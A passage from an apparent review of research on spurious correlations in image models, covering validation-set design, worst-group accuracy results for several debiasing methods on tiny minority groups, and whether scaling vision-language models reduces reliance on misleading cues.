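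*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) used a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched pictures in the training set, and removed them from the validation set too, to avoid leaking information about the test set. This is fairer if developers have no such pictures. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* examines more generally how shifts in the validation data affect different methods. A developer who knows roughly how conditions will change can reasonably build that change into the validation set. But the score then depends partly on that knowledge, so every method in a comparison should have the same access to it.

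### Very small groups and current methods

Delzer and Bender tested what happens when validation data are both scarce and biased. For most tasks they used 800 training images and 200 validation images, with eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. A model that is right half the time on a minority group has a 25% chance of classifying both validation images correctly, and one that is right 80% of the time has a 64% chance, so a search over many settings can easily choose the worse model. On one CelebA task, the setting that did best in validation did not do best on the test set.

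The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent. Squares are artificial images in which background brightness is the cue. The Follicles task is to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, with size as the cue. In the tissue images, the cue is a colour difference between two hospitals. The last column shows results for counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which uses an image generator to create training pictures in which only the cue has changed.

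| Task | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Tissue images | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The worst-performing CelebA group had only 165 test images, so the difference in accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO amounts to two images. The margin of error for either score is more than 7 percentage points.

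CFKD had the best average over groups on six of nine data sets, but the comparison favours it. CFKD used a network trained on unbiased data, instead of a human expert, to check its generated pictures, and the other methods had no such help. Bender also helped invent CFKD. The researchers applied group DRO to networks that had already fitted the training data, and in most tasks they retrained the last layer on only eight already-seen pictures per group, so both methods had little loss left to learn from. These results are better evidence that established remedies work poorly on tiny groups than that CFKD is the best replacement.

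With larger data sets, methods that use no group labels now come close to those that do. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) clusters the training images, generates extra images for the sparse clusters and builds a balanced validation set from generated images. It reaches 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for last-layer retraining with group labels. On MetaShift it does better than retraining, at 79.1% against 72.8%. It depends on an image generator and an encoder already trained on other data, so part of its improvement comes from outside the benchmark.

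### Whether scale closes the gap

Larger models with more training data make fewer errors overall, so we might expect the gap between groups to shrink as well. Yang and colleagues found consistent gains in worst-group accuracy when they pretrained on larger and more varied sets of images. For text, the standard version of BERT was competitive with the other language models they tried.

Making the model larger seems to help less. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 models that connect images with text. Size was the best predictor of overall performance (correlation 0.68), but its correlation with bias on tasks with several cues was only 0.05. When only size varied, larger models gained an average of 2.6% on ImageNet but lost 4.2% in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a data set of cars with misleading surroundings.

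*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language models that answer questions about images. On a set of images with spurious cues, the highest accuracy was 37.9%, about 3 points below random guessing. Accuracy was 35 to 67 points higher on images without the cues. Changing the prompt didn't fix the problem. Fine-tuning on examples with varied spurious correlations helped with correlations not seen in training, but accuracy on images without the cues fell as the share of these examples in the fine-tuning data grew.

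The benchmark's images were chosen because they are misleading, so these gaps don't measure how often such errors occur in normal use. The models tested, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, are also well behind the best current ones. Scale had not closed the gap in these tests, but newer models may have.

The cause of a failure is also harder to find in these models. Outside researchers often don't know how common each combination of object and background was in the training data, and few could afford to retrain a large model on a balanced set. They can still change an image's background, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's answer changes.
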